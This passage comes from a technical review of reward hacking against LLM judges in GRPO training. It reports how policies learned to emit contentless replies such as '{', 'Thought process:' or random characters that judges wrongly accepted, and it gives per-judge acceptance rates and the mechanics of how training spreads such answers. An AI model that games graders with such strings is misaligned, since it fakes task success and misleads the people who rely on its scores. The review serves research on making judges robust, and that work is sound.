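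These judges nonetheless grade ordinary answers well. Five of the researchers labelled 500 answers by hand and measured each judge's agreement with their labels using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. GPT-4o scored 0.90, Qwen2.5-72B 0.88, Llama 3 70B 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.80. A developer choosing between the two Qwen judges by agreement would therefore pick the 72B model, even though it accepts contentless strings about five times as often as the 7B model.

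### A fine-tuned judge that accepted "{"

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) also found this weakness while looking for a better way to check mathematical answers. The usual checker is a program that applies fixed rules. In their tests, such programs almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected 14% of correct ones on average, for example when the policy wrote 45° and the reference was π/4.

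Their remedy was to check answers with rules first and send a judge only the ones the rules rejected. An answer with no content can't match the reference under the rules, so it always reaches the judge.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and no KL penalty. Training worked with an ordinary small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, as the judge. The policy's best average score on six mathematics tests was 57.3, compared with 55.0 using the rules alone.

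Huang and colleagues then tried to improve that judge by fine-tuning it on about 20,000 of its own judgments, keeping only those that agreed with GPT-4o's. On a fixed set of answers that the rules had rejected, its TPR rose from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were correct rose from 68% to 73%.

It was the worse one to train against. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o served as the gold grader and scored the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions. For about 450 steps, its grades and the training reward moved together. Then the training reward jumped while GPT-4o's grades fell steeply. The policy had learned to reply with a single symbol such as "{", or with long runs of random characters.

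The same thing happened on two other datasets, after about 400 and 200 steps. The table gives the best score from each run. The first two rows are averages over the mathematics tests, and the third is accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

| Training data | Before training | Rules alone | Rules and General-Verifier | Rules and the fine-tuned judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (mathematics) | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.0 | 55.6 |
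| Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | 41.0 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (general science) | 36.4 | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

These are best scores, so they understate the damage by the end of a run. Even so, the policy never rose above its starting level on the science questions. General-Verifier did well on all three datasets despite its poor worst case in the audit by Zhao and colleagues, so a policy does not always find a judge's errors.

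GPT-4o is an awkward choice of gold grader because it often accepted a colon under Zhao and colleagues' prompt. Huang and colleagues used a different prompt, which asked for a step-by-step comparison. They checked GPT-4o's labels on 1,000 ordinary answers against two people's and found a kappa of 0.93, but this is little evidence of how well it grades contentless answers. Still, GPT-4o rejected enough contentless answers for the two curves to separate, and any it wrongly accepted would have made the gap look smaller than it was.

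### Testing judges on symbols

After these runs, Huang and colleagues tested 16 judges on 471 mathematics problems with 13 kinds of bad answer. Most of the 13 kinds have some content, either a claim that the answer is correct or instructions to the judge. One kind is just a lone symbol, and the table gives the share of problems on which some of the judges accepted one.

| Judge | Lone symbols accepted (%) |
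|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 44.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.7 |
| The fine-tuned judge | 29.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 23.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 18.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3 |
| General-Verifier | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4 |
| xVerify-3B | 0.2 |

The fine-tuned judge scores only six points worse than the model it came from, which seems too small a difference to explain why the policy exploited only one of them. The difference is probably small because the score averages over several symbols. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested "{" separately on the same 471 problems. The fine-tuned judge accepted it on 63% and the original model on 13%.

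xVerify is a family of judges fine-tuned to return a verdict with no reasoning before it. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy against xVerify-3B, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grades at every checkpoint they list, up to step 550. They give two possible reasons for its resistance. A judge that writes no reasoning has no intermediate text for a strange answer to derail, and training on plain right-or-wrong labels may teach a model to ignore surface features.

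The audit by Zhao and colleagues is evidence that the first reason is not enough on its own. Their general-purpose judges also had to reply with only YES or NO, and Llama 3 70B still accepted four in five strings that had no content. The judge's training examples probably matter more than the form of its verdict.

### Judges from 2026

GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 4 Sonnet date from 2024 and 2025. Lyu and colleagues published more recent figures in November 2026. They tested open models as judges, using one fixed string for each of 14 kinds of bad answer, including "{" and "Thought process:". The table shows the percentage of the 471 problems on which each judge accepted those two strings.

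| Judge | "{" | "Thought process:" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (2026) | 84.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (2026) | 0 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69 | 86 |
| Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge | 63 | 61 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 13 | 37 |
| xVerify-0.5B | 0.4 or less | 0.4 or less |

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has one major weakness, which is that it accepts "{" as an answer. The only other strings it accepted were "Thought process:" and a fake system message, the latter on 0.6% of problems. The ten strings that Zhao and colleagues used don't include "{", so testing with only those strings could have made this judge look nearly safe.

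Qwen3.8-27B, with the same prompt and settings, accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems, the word "True" on 0.4%, and none of the other strings. A recent general-purpose judge can therefore reject these strings almost every time, but not all recent judges do. The other 2026 judge accepted "{" more often than any older judge in the table.

These two models are also not a representative sample. Lyu and colleagues wanted to train a policy against a judge that accepted at least one string about 10% of the time, so they kept Qwen3.6 and dropped Qwen3.8. They tested both models only on mathematics, with reasoning mode switched off, and tested no proprietary models.

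Qwen2.5-7B accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of problems in this test, while Zhao and colleagues found rates of 14.7% on GSM8K, 24.2% on MATH and 3.9% on AIME for the same model and string. The two tests used different problems and different instructions. Zhao and colleagues' prompt required a one-word verdict, whereas Lyu and colleagues let the judge write up to 1,024 tokens and took the verdict from that text. A false positive rate therefore applies to a judge with a particular prompt and settings, and it may change if any of them changes.

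### The judge may solve the question itself

Zhao and colleagues favour the explanation that large judges sometimes solve the question themselves and compare their own solution, instead of the policy's answer, with the reference. They first observed this in Claude 4 Sonnet, even though their prompt told it to compare the policy's answer with the reference. They rarely saw it in other models, but a judge that replies with one word could be doing something similar without writing it down.

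If the judge solves the problem itself and compares its own result with the reference answer, it ignores the policy's answer. For example, when the reference answer is 18, the judge works out 18, finds that it matches the reference, and returns yes, whatever the policy wrote.

A judge that always relied on its own solution would also accept a wrong answer such as "17", but these judges reject most ordinary wrong answers. The explanation therefore works only if the judge relies on its own solution mainly when the reply, such as a lone colon, contains no answer to compare with the reference.

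To test the hypothesis, the researchers removed the question from the prompt, so the judge saw only the reply and the reference answer and had nothing to solve. The table gives the average false positive rate (FPR) over the ten strings, in per cent.

| Test set | Qwen2.5-72B, with question | Qwen2.5-72B, without | Qwen2.5-7B, with question | Qwen2.5-7B, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4 | 4.9 | 9.0 | 0.2 |
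| NaturalReasoning | 62.3 | 50.1 | 15.2 | 2.3 |
| GSM8K | 87.6 | 0.0 | 12.8 | 0.7 |
| MATH | 78.7 | 2.8 | 22.1 | 6.1 |
| AIME | 54.0 | 0.0 | 3.9 | 0.0 |

On mathematics, leaving out the question took the larger judge from accepting most contentless strings to accepting almost none. Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving it out when grading mathematics but advise caution elsewhere, because a judge often needs the question to tell whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. The test measured only false positives, so it doesn't show how many correct answers a judge would wrongly reject without the question.

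They call this a partial validation, which seems right. Removing the question stops the judge from solving it, but also makes the prompt much shorter, so the mismatch between a colon and "18" is easier to notice. Either change could have lowered the rate.

The NaturalReasoning results count against the hypothesis, because Qwen2.5-72B still accepted half of the contentless strings there when it had no question to solve. The prompt that Lyu and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also leaves out the question, so the hypothesis can't explain why that model accepted "{" 84.7% of the time.

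If a judge solves questions itself, it should be fooled more often on those it can solve. GPT-4o's average rate was indeed higher on grade-school arithmetic (21.5%) than on competition problems (3.6%), as was o1's (17.6% and 0.4%). Claude 4 Sonnet's average rate instead rose from 4.7% on arithmetic to 28.2% on competition problems. Llama 3 8B was fooled 82.0% of the time on the competition problems, though such a small model, limited to a one-word reply, probably hadn't solved most of them. General-Verifier is even smaller, at 1.5 billion parameters, and its prompt told it not to solve the question.

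A more direct test would be to have each judge answer the questions first, then compare its false positive rate on questions it got right with its rate on those it got wrong. Zhao and colleagues leave explaining the mechanism to later work.

### The judge may fill in the missing answer

Huang and colleagues published a record of the fine-tuned judge's reasoning that suggests a different mistake. The question was to add 1/10, 2/20 and 3/30, the reference answer was 0.3, and the policy's whole reply was "{". The judge described that reply as a set containing the single element 0.3, argued at length that such a set is equivalent to the number, and accepted the answer.

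The judge took the 0.3 from the reference and put it inside the policy's bracket without solving the sum. An opening brace is especially likely to prompt this mistake because it begins a set in mathematics. The same mistake would explain why Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepts "{" so readily without seeing the question, but this is a guess because Lyu and colleagues don't publish that model's reasoning.

"Thought process:" and "Solution" also lead the reader to expect something after them. In the prompt that Zhao and colleagues gave general-purpose judges, the reference answer comes right after the policy's reply, so the opener is followed by the correct answer. This order can't fully explain the problem, because General-Verifier's prompt puts the reference first and it still accepts "Thought process:" on most AIME problems. The order is still worth testing, and it is easy to change.

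In another example from Huang and colleagues, the reply was a long string of random characters. The judge copied out the string and, with no further reasoning, declared the two answers equivalent.

These explanations are compatible, and different judges may fail in different ways. A simple bias toward accepting answers seems less likely as a general cause. Llama 3 70B comes closest to showing one, but its verdicts on ordinary answers match human verdicts well, which would be impossible if it accepted nearly every answer.

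### The effect of size

Larger judges do not reliably have lower false positive rates. Zhao and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The smallest model had the lowest rate, but only because it was a poor judge overall, with a kappa of 0.10 for agreement with human judgments. The rate rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

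They suggest that models in each size range compare answers differently. The smallest model outputs no whenever two strings look different. Models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters detect rough similarities in meaning but can't check them closely, so they output yes too often. At 7 and 14 billion, models can compare precisely, and the largest ones start to solve the question themselves. This explanation fits the curve, but they proposed it after seeing the curve, and only the last part has been tested at all.

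Huang and colleagues found no such rise in the largest models. Their rates for lone symbols were 3.4% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 8.3% for 7B, 0.9% for 14B, 2.1% for 32B and 0.4% for 72B. On this evidence, Qwen2.5-72B is among the safest judges available, but it is among the worst in Zhao and colleagues' audit.

The prompts probably account for much of the difference. Huang and colleagues describe a standard prompt for general-purpose judges that leaves out the question and includes an instruction to reject nonsensical answers. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question, Qwen2.5-72B was also almost never fooled on mathematics, and it did at least as well as the 7-billion-parameter model on all three mathematical test sets. The two studies then agree fairly well that, in mathematics, the largest Qwen2.5 judge is easily fooled only when the prompt includes the question.

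Specializing in mathematics made judges worse at every size Huang and colleagues tested. Qwen2.5-Math-72B accepted lone symbols on 18.9% of problems, while the general model of the same size did so on 0.4%. Models trained heavily to solve problems may be more likely to supply an answer where none exists, though the researchers didn't test this.

Extra computation at judging time did not reliably help either. When Zhao and colleagues had judges write out their reasoning and took the majority of five verdicts, the rate fell for some judges and rose for others.

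### Pairwise judging

All the rates above come from pointwise judges with a reference answer. There is little direct evidence that blank or punctuation-only answers win pairwise comparisons. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) showed that a fixed reply designed to win can win most comparisons even though it is unrelated to the prompt, but plain fixed replies such as "Pick me!" won fewer than 1%.

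The second half of that result is mildly reassuring, since a judge that rejects "Pick me!" would probably also reject a colon. But it comes from comparisons with GPT-4's answers. In a GRPO group, the other answers come from the policy being trained, and on a hard question they may all be wrong. A judge could well prefer a blank answer to a confident error, as some people would.

The explanations above also apply only partly to a judge without a reference answer, because it has no correct answer to copy into an open bracket. It could still solve the question itself, but its solution would match neither the blank nor the wrong answer, so it would have to choose between them on other grounds.

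### Rubrics and harmlessness

The closest evidence for rubrics concerns incomplete answers rather than answers with no content. *MetaRubric* (October 2026) uses the term "Vacuous Credit" for when a judge gives an answer credit for a criterion even though the answer omits the information or action the criterion requires. If this happens often enough, GRPO can reinforce generic statements in place of specific ones.

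A blank answer would score well only if the judge made many such errors. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies 12,956 rubric items for 500 prompts. Most of the reward weight went to items that ask whether something is present in the answer, which a blank answer can satisfy only if the judge makes a mistake. A smaller share went to items that penalize errors or unwanted content. A blank answer can avoid those penalties, as the contentless answer did in the Moon example. Typical rubrics therefore give some protection against blank answers, but a rubric made up mostly of prohibitions would not.

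Harmlessness judging is the purest example of that kind of rubric. If a judge must pick the less harmful of two replies to a dangerous request, and one gives instructions while the other is blank, it should pick the blank one. That choice would be correct, and the fault would lie in judging only harm. Bai and colleagues found a similar problem with human judges when their crowdworkers favoured evasive replies.

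Some developers write scoring criteria to prevent this. Under the scoring guide in *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which covers models that take images as well as text, a bare refusal such as "I can't answer this question" scores 0 for harmlessness unless it offers a useful next step or tries to reduce the harm. The top scores of 2 and 3 require a detailed, well-reasoned explanation. A blank reply would presumably score 0 as well, but judges can depart from their instructions, as those in the audit did when told to reject incomplete answers. Researchers could test this directly by submitting blank and colon-only answers to harmlessness judges and counting how often the answers pass, as Zhao and colleagues did for correctness.

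## How training finds and spreads the answers a judge wrongly accepts

A judge's mistake changes what the policy learns only if the policy produces the misjudged answer and gets more reward for it than for its other answers. When the mistakes are random, correct answers usually still get more reward. But when the judge reliably accepts one string with no content, that string can get more reward than the policy's genuine attempts, especially on questions the policy mostly gets wrong.

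### Random error

Suppose a judge errs at random and the policy answers correctly with probability $c$. The policy's average reward is

$$\text{TPR} \cdot c + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - c) = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,c$$

With a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20%, a policy that is right 30% of the time gets an average reward of 0.38, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.56. A judge that made no errors would give them 0.30 and 0.60. The errors narrow the gap from 0.30 to 0.18, but the better policy still gets more reward. This holds whenever the TPR exceeds the FPR. Statisticians call this difference, TPR minus FPR, Youden's index, or $J$.

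Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what $J$ means for GRPO. In the simplest version of their model, a policy gives either a good or a bad answer to a prompt, and $p$ is the probability of a bad one. With small training steps, $p$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\, \frac{J}{\sigma}\, \left[p(1-p)\right]^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything that multiplies $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ sets the direction. Bad answers die out if $J$ is positive and take over if it is negative. The size of $J$ mainly affects the speed, and the researchers estimate that training takes about twice as many steps at a $J$ of 0.5 as at a $J$ of 1.

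The researchers tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter policy on about 10,000 Python problems. They took accurate verdicts from unit tests and flipped some at random. The policy solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training. The table shows how many it solved afterwards, averaged over five runs.

| $J$ | TPR (%) | FPR (%) | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100 | 0 | 20.8 |
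| 0.7 | 90 | 20 | 18.6 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 0 | 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 70 | 14.6 |
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 13.4 |
| −0.1 | 50 | 60 | 0.2 |

The policy improved at every positive value of $J$, and false positives did more harm than false negatives at the same $J$. When $J$ was only slightly below zero, the policy lost almost all of its accuracy. Rad and colleagues suggest that this fall may be steeper than the theory predicts because their software gave a score of zero to answers over the length limit. The runs lasted 1,410 steps, too few to show whether training with a noisy checker would eventually catch up with training on accurate verdicts.

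These experiments had no KL penalty. In the theory, adding one stops $p$ from reaching 0 or 1. Instead, $p$ settles below its starting value if $J$ is positive and above it if $J$ is negative, so the penalty limits the damage from a misleading judge but can't make the judge useful.

This is hard to apply to real judges because $J$ depends on which wrong answers the policy gives. The judge described earlier accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of ordinary wrong ones, but it accepts "Solution" 90% of the time. While "Solution" is rare, $J$ is about 0.6. If all of the policy's wrong answers became "Solution", the FPR would be 90% and $J$ would be −0.1, even though the judge had not changed.

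The theory allows error rates to change over time but doesn't predict how a policy would change them. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of reward errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) say the largest gap in the field is the lack of a theory of errors that the policy can learn to trigger.

### When a contentless answer gains

In GRPO, a contentless string gains if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the group's average answer. Suppose the judge gives yes-or-no verdicts on a group of eight answers and accepts a share $q$ of them. The average reward is $q$. The variance is $q(1-q)$ if the software divides by eight, as in the earlier tables, or $\frac{8}{7}q(1-q)$ if it divides by seven, as many training libraries do. With the second convention, an accepted answer has the advantage

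$$A = \frac{1-q}{\sqrt{\frac{8}{7}\,q(1-q)}} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

This is about 1.9 when the judge accepts 20% of the group and 0.7 when it accepts 64%. A rejected answer has an advantage of $-\sqrt{7q/(8(1-q))}$. If the judge accepts a string with probability $f$, the string's average advantage is therefore roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{7}{8}} \cdot \frac{f - q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

This is positive when $f$ is greater than $q$. The table applies it to "{", using the 63% acceptance rate of Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge.

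| Share of group accepted | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected | Average advantage of "{" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +1.87 | −0.47 | +1.01 |
| 40% | +1.15 | −0.76 | +0.44 |
| 64% | +0.70 | −1.25 | −0.02 |
| 80% | +0.47 | −1.87 | −0.40 |

With the same judge, training strongly reinforces the same string on hard questions and penalizes it on easy ones. To become more common at first, the string only has to earn more than the policy's typical attempt. If $f$ is between $q$ and the TPR, the string meets this condition but still earns less than a correct answer. If it then spreads quickly, the policy may stop producing correct answers before their higher reward can make them more common.

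The extreme case is a question the policy can't answer at all. If the judge correctly rejects all eight answers, the policy learns nothing from the group. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) treats this loss of signal as a basic weakness of GRPO and reduces it by adding artificial reward samples to such groups. A false positive also restores the signal, but it trains the policy toward an answer the judge should have rejected. If the judge accepts one blank answer and rejects seven genuine attempts, the blank gets an advantage of 2.47 and each attempt gets −0.35, so the policy learns only the judge's mistake from that group.

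Pairwise judging has a different threshold. When the reward is a win rate, a judge that chose by coin flip would give a blank answer one half on average, the same as everything else, so the blank would have no tendency to spread. Let $w$ be the probability that the judge prefers a contentless answer to one of the policy's genuine answers, and let $s$ be the share of contentless answers in the group. The average rewards are approximately

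$$\text{contentless: } \tfrac{s}{2} + (1-s)w \qquad \text{genuine: } s(1-w) + \tfrac{1-s}{2}$$

and the difference between them is $w - \frac{1}{2}$, whatever the value of $s$. A contentless answer therefore needs a systematic preference in its favour, and any such preference continues to reward it as it spreads. A cost on longer answers could also tip an even contest towards the blank.

$w$ can exceed one half even if the judge always prefers a correct answer to a blank. Suppose such a judge prefers a blank to a wrong answer 70% of the time, and the policy is right 20% of the time. Then $w$ is 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56, and training makes blanks more likely. No one has measured $w$ for blank answers in a real training run, so this example shows only how pairwise training could go wrong.

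### Selecting for the judge's mistakes

Training reinforces the answers that the judge scores highest, and these are more likely than others to be overrated. For example, a developer might sample many answers and keep only the one with the top score. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is contentless and the judge gives it 9 out of 9, while no genuine answer scores above 8. With ten samples, the developer has a 1% chance of keeping a contentless answer. With 100 samples the chance is about 10%, and with 1,000 it is 63%. The judge makes mistakes at the same rate in each case, but a larger sample is more likely to include one.

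How harmful this becomes depends on how often the judge makes very large errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the answer's true value and $X$ is the error. If the error is light-tailed, as in a normal distribution, very large errors are exponentially rare. If it is heavy-tailed, they are much more common. Formally, $X$ is heavy-tailed if

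$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx} \, P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

Suppose $V$ and $X$ are independent, and a developer keeps only answers whose reward exceeds a threshold, then raises it. If $V$ has no upper limit and the error's tail is light enough, the average true value of the kept answers grows without limit. If the error's tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than that of $V$, the average true value returns to what it would be with no selection, because nearly every answer above a very high threshold is there due to a huge error.

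A KL penalty doesn't reliably stop training from spreading wrongly accepted answers when the judge's errors are heavy-tailed. For example, the starting policy might give a certain answer once in a million times, and the judge might mistakenly award it 10,000 points. A policy that gives this answer 1% of the time raises the average reward by about 100 points, with a KL divergence of only about 0.08. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed rewards, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

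This result doesn't apply directly to most of the judges described so far, because yes-or-no verdicts, scores from 0 to 9 and win rates all have a maximum, and the researchers say that a bounded reward prevents the problem they describe. The two reward models they tested, which produce unbounded scores, also appeared light-tailed. But a maximum only stops a wrongly accepted answer from earning more than a perfect one. In the run by Zhao and colleagues, "Thought Process:" only had to earn the same reward as a correct answer.

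Training can also reach contentless answers much more easily than most strings that exploit a reward model. Using an automated search, Kwa and colleagues found a token sequence with an unusually high score, but it was so improbable that a policy would need a KL divergence of about 1,340 to produce it every time. If the starting policy gives "Thought process:" once in 1,000 answers, giving it every time takes a divergence of only 6.9. Wang and colleagues describe strong optimization as pushing policies towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data. A bare opener may well be rare there, but many ordinary answers begin with one, so a small change to the policy is enough to produce it alone.

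### Which string the policy exploits first

Lyu and colleagues tested whether exposure (propensity multiplied by FPR) predicts which wrongly accepted answer a policy will exploit first. All their judges were pointwise and had a reference answer.

The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained with GRPO on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Training ran for 300 steps, and in each step the policy gave eight answers to each of 32 problems, or 256 answers per step. The judge's verdict was the only reward, there was no KL penalty, and a rule-based checker was the gold grader.

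Before training, only 19 of this policy's 174,760 answers were any of the 14 kinds of bad answer the researchers wanted to study. To make these answers more common, they first fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing about a quarter of them with bad strings. Each of the 14 strings made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. The researchers made three versions of the policy and rotated the shares so that every string had each share once. Only two of the strings, "{" and "Thought process:", had no content.

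Before each run, they measured the propensities and recorded which string had the highest exposure. They counted a string as exploited when the share of evaluation answers in which it fooled the judge was at least 5 percentage points higher than at the start, for two evaluations in a row.

The 36 main runs used seven judges. Twenty-four runs covered every combination of four judges, hard or easy problems, and the three versions of the policy. Nine tested the three other judges on hard problems, and three were controls without planted strings. The policy exploited at least one string in 12 runs. The table shows how often each measure ranked the first exploited string at the top. It also gives each measure's AUROC, the chance that it ranks an exploited string above an unexploited one, for the group of 24 runs.

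| Measure | First exploited string ranked top (of 12 runs) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 0.974 |
| FPR alone | 6 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 | 0.847 |

In five of the 12 runs, the first string the policy exploited had neither the highest false positive rate nor the highest propensity. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers predicted exploitation worse than guessing would, with an AUROC of 0.379.

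Exposure also predicted when exploitation would begin. Multiplying exposure by 256 gives the expected number of wrongly rewarded answers per step at the start of training. Doubling that number roughly halved the time to exploitation. On the fitted curve, exploitation begins at about step 140 with two such answers per step and about step 70 with four. In the main runs, no string was exploited when the expected number was below 1.92 per step. That threshold is specific to this setup and might be lower in longer runs.

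These results help explain why Huang and colleagues' policy exploited their fine-tuned judge but not the model it came from. When Lyu and colleagues trained the same three versions of their policy against both judges on hard problems, all three exploited the fine-tuned judge, but only one exploited the original. That run was also the only one against the original judge in which any string's exposure passed the 1.92 level. The original judge had lower false positive rates for "{" and "Thought process:", so most strings earned too little reward to spread.

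### Hard and easy problems

Before the planted strings were added, the policy solved hard problems 17% of the time and easy problems 76% of the time. All 12 cases of exploitation happened on hard problems, even though some strings on easy problems had more than nine expected rewards per step. Of the 12 matched pairs of runs, seven showed exploitation only on the hard set.

Early in training, the judges accepted 14.7% of the bad strings on both hard and easy problems, but training rewarded each wrongly accepted string more on the hard ones. The three judges that were easiest to fool accepted 19% to 23% of all answers on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones, so an accepted answer had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. On the easy set, the judges also accepted many of the bad strings less often than the average answer in the group, so training made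 those strings less likely on balance.

A score that combines propensity with the average advantage derived above raised the AUROC from 0.974 to 0.993, mainly by ranking strings on easy problems lower. Some versions of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation. In those versions, an accepted answer would have an advantage of about 0.8 on hard problems and under 0.4 on easy ones, so the difference would be smaller but would not disappear.

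Difficulty may not account for the whole difference, because the hard and easy problems came partly from different sources and Lyu and colleagues didn't train on sets from a single source. Still, the arithmetic gives good reason to think difficulty matters. The arithmetic also means that developers face the greatest risk on the problems where the policy has the most to learn.

### Blocking one string and later takeovers

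In four further runs, the researchers repeated an earlier run but added a rule that always rejected one string. In two of these, they blocked the string with the highest false positive rate, and the policy exploited the same string as before. In the other two, they blocked the string that the policy had exploited first, and the policy exploited a different one. Exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later than it had without the rule.

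Exposure predicted the first exploited string in three of the four blocked runs, while false-positive rate alone predicted it in none. In the fourth run, exposure pointed to a fake system message that the judge accepted 30% of the time. The judge accepted 26% of all the starting policy's answers, so the message had almost no advantage over an average answer. A string with lower exposure but a higher false-positive rate spread instead.

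A policy can also switch strings without any intervention. This happened in some of six runs with a much smaller planted share, where two strings made up only 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. Two of the six runs are the closest test of contentless answers, because their judge was Qwen2.5-7B and their planted strings were "{" and "Thought process:". The table shows the starting figures from one of these two runs.

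| String | Propensity | FPR | Expected rewards per step | Exploited from step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | 40 |
| "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | 50 |

The policy exploited "{" first because it produced "{" nearly four times as often as "Thought process:". By step 300, "Thought process:" had replaced it. The order was the same in the second run, but "Thought process:" didn't become common until step 170.

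The switch happens because the threshold for gaining rises during training. At first the judge accepts about a fifth of the answers in a typical group, and it accepts both strings much more often. Once "{" fills most of the group, the average acceptance rate approaches 69%, the rate for "{". Another "{" then has almost no advantage, but "Thought process:", at 86%, still has one. A string with a lower FPR can win early in training if the policy produces it often, and a string with a higher FPR can displace it later if the policy still produces that second string occasionally. The final state of a collapsed run, such as Zhao and colleagues', may therefore not show which string started the collapse.

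### How much depends on the starting policy

The main limitation of these experiments is that the researchers had to plant the strings. They used one small policy, trained it for 300 steps on one type of problem, and looked for 14 kinds of bad answer they already knew about. The policy didn't exploit the judge in any of the three control runs without planted strings. It might have learned to with longer training, but the experiments don't show that it would.

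Other policies, including those that Zhao and colleagues and Huang and colleagues trained from pretrained models, have found a judge's mistakes without planted strings. Gupta and Joshi also describe a study by Li, Wu and Liu in which five of ten runs with the same judge and mathematics problems collapsed, most of them into empty answers within about 170 steps.

One possible reason for the difference is that pretrained models give unfinished or oddly formatted answers more often than models that have learned to follow instructions. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) report some evidence on this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained models on sums of decimal numbers, using a program to compare each answer with the correct one, and deliberately added errors to the program. One version accepted any answer that contained the word "python". Two pretrained models collapsed when trained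 with it. An instruction-trained model never produced the word and learned the sums about as well as it would have with an accurate checker.

The same study compared random and systematic errors directly. The table shows the percentage of new sums that each pretrained model solved after training.

| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
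| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

With "Certainly", the policies learned to put the word in front of a genuine attempt, so they still improved until nearly every answer earned full reward. With "python", they learned to write code with an invented output. Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by what they call conditional advantage, the average advantage that answers containing a phrase would have if the checker were accurate. They trained OLMo3-7B with 51 different three-word phrases as false-positive triggers, and four of them show the pattern.

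| Phrase | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Phrases that usually accompany correct answers led to a plateau. Phrases that usually accompany wrong answers caused collapse if they were common and faded away if they were rarer. A contentless answer is never correct, so its conditional advantage can't be positive, and it belongs in the second group.

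Exposure alone doesn't explain the result for "let me verify" well. At 5.9% of 256 answers, the phrase earned about 15 guaranteed rewards per step, several times the level at which strings took hold in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues. The policy learned these sums quickly, which raised the average reward and left the phrase with little advantage. The phrase is also only a small part of a long answer, so training has to separate it from the surrounding text. A contentless answer is only the string, which probably makes the string easier to reinforce.

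The false positive also has to be reliable. When Egashira and colleagues had the checker accept "python" only half the time, the policies didn't exploit it and learned almost normally. At 80%, the Qwen model began to collapse, then started to recover after about step 100. That recovery is expected if the policy kept finding some correct answers, since those earned a reward every time and "python" earned one only 80% of the time.

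Gupta and Joshi report that researchers planted eight biases in rubric judges. Policies trained with those judges learned to exploit six of the biases, after 68 to 478 training steps, but did not learn to exploit the other two.

### Why training can also tolerate an imperfect judge

The title of Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye's *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) seems to contradict much of this. They trained Qwen3-8B on Python problems, using unit tests as an accurate checker and then corrupting the results. In their main experiment, they flipped all the test results for a group of answers together, with a fixed probability.

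With accurate tests, the policy scored an average of 0.890 late in training. When the researchers flipped up to 20% of groups, the average stayed within 1 percentage point of that. It was 2 points lower at 30% and fell sharply once they flipped 40% or more. The researchers used only 90 validation problems and three to six runs at each setting, so the true losses could be larger. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

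Flipping a whole group is a mild form of noise because it reverses every advantage at the same time. If $A$ is the set of advantages under accurate tests and the researchers flip a group with probability $p$, the expected advantages are

$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

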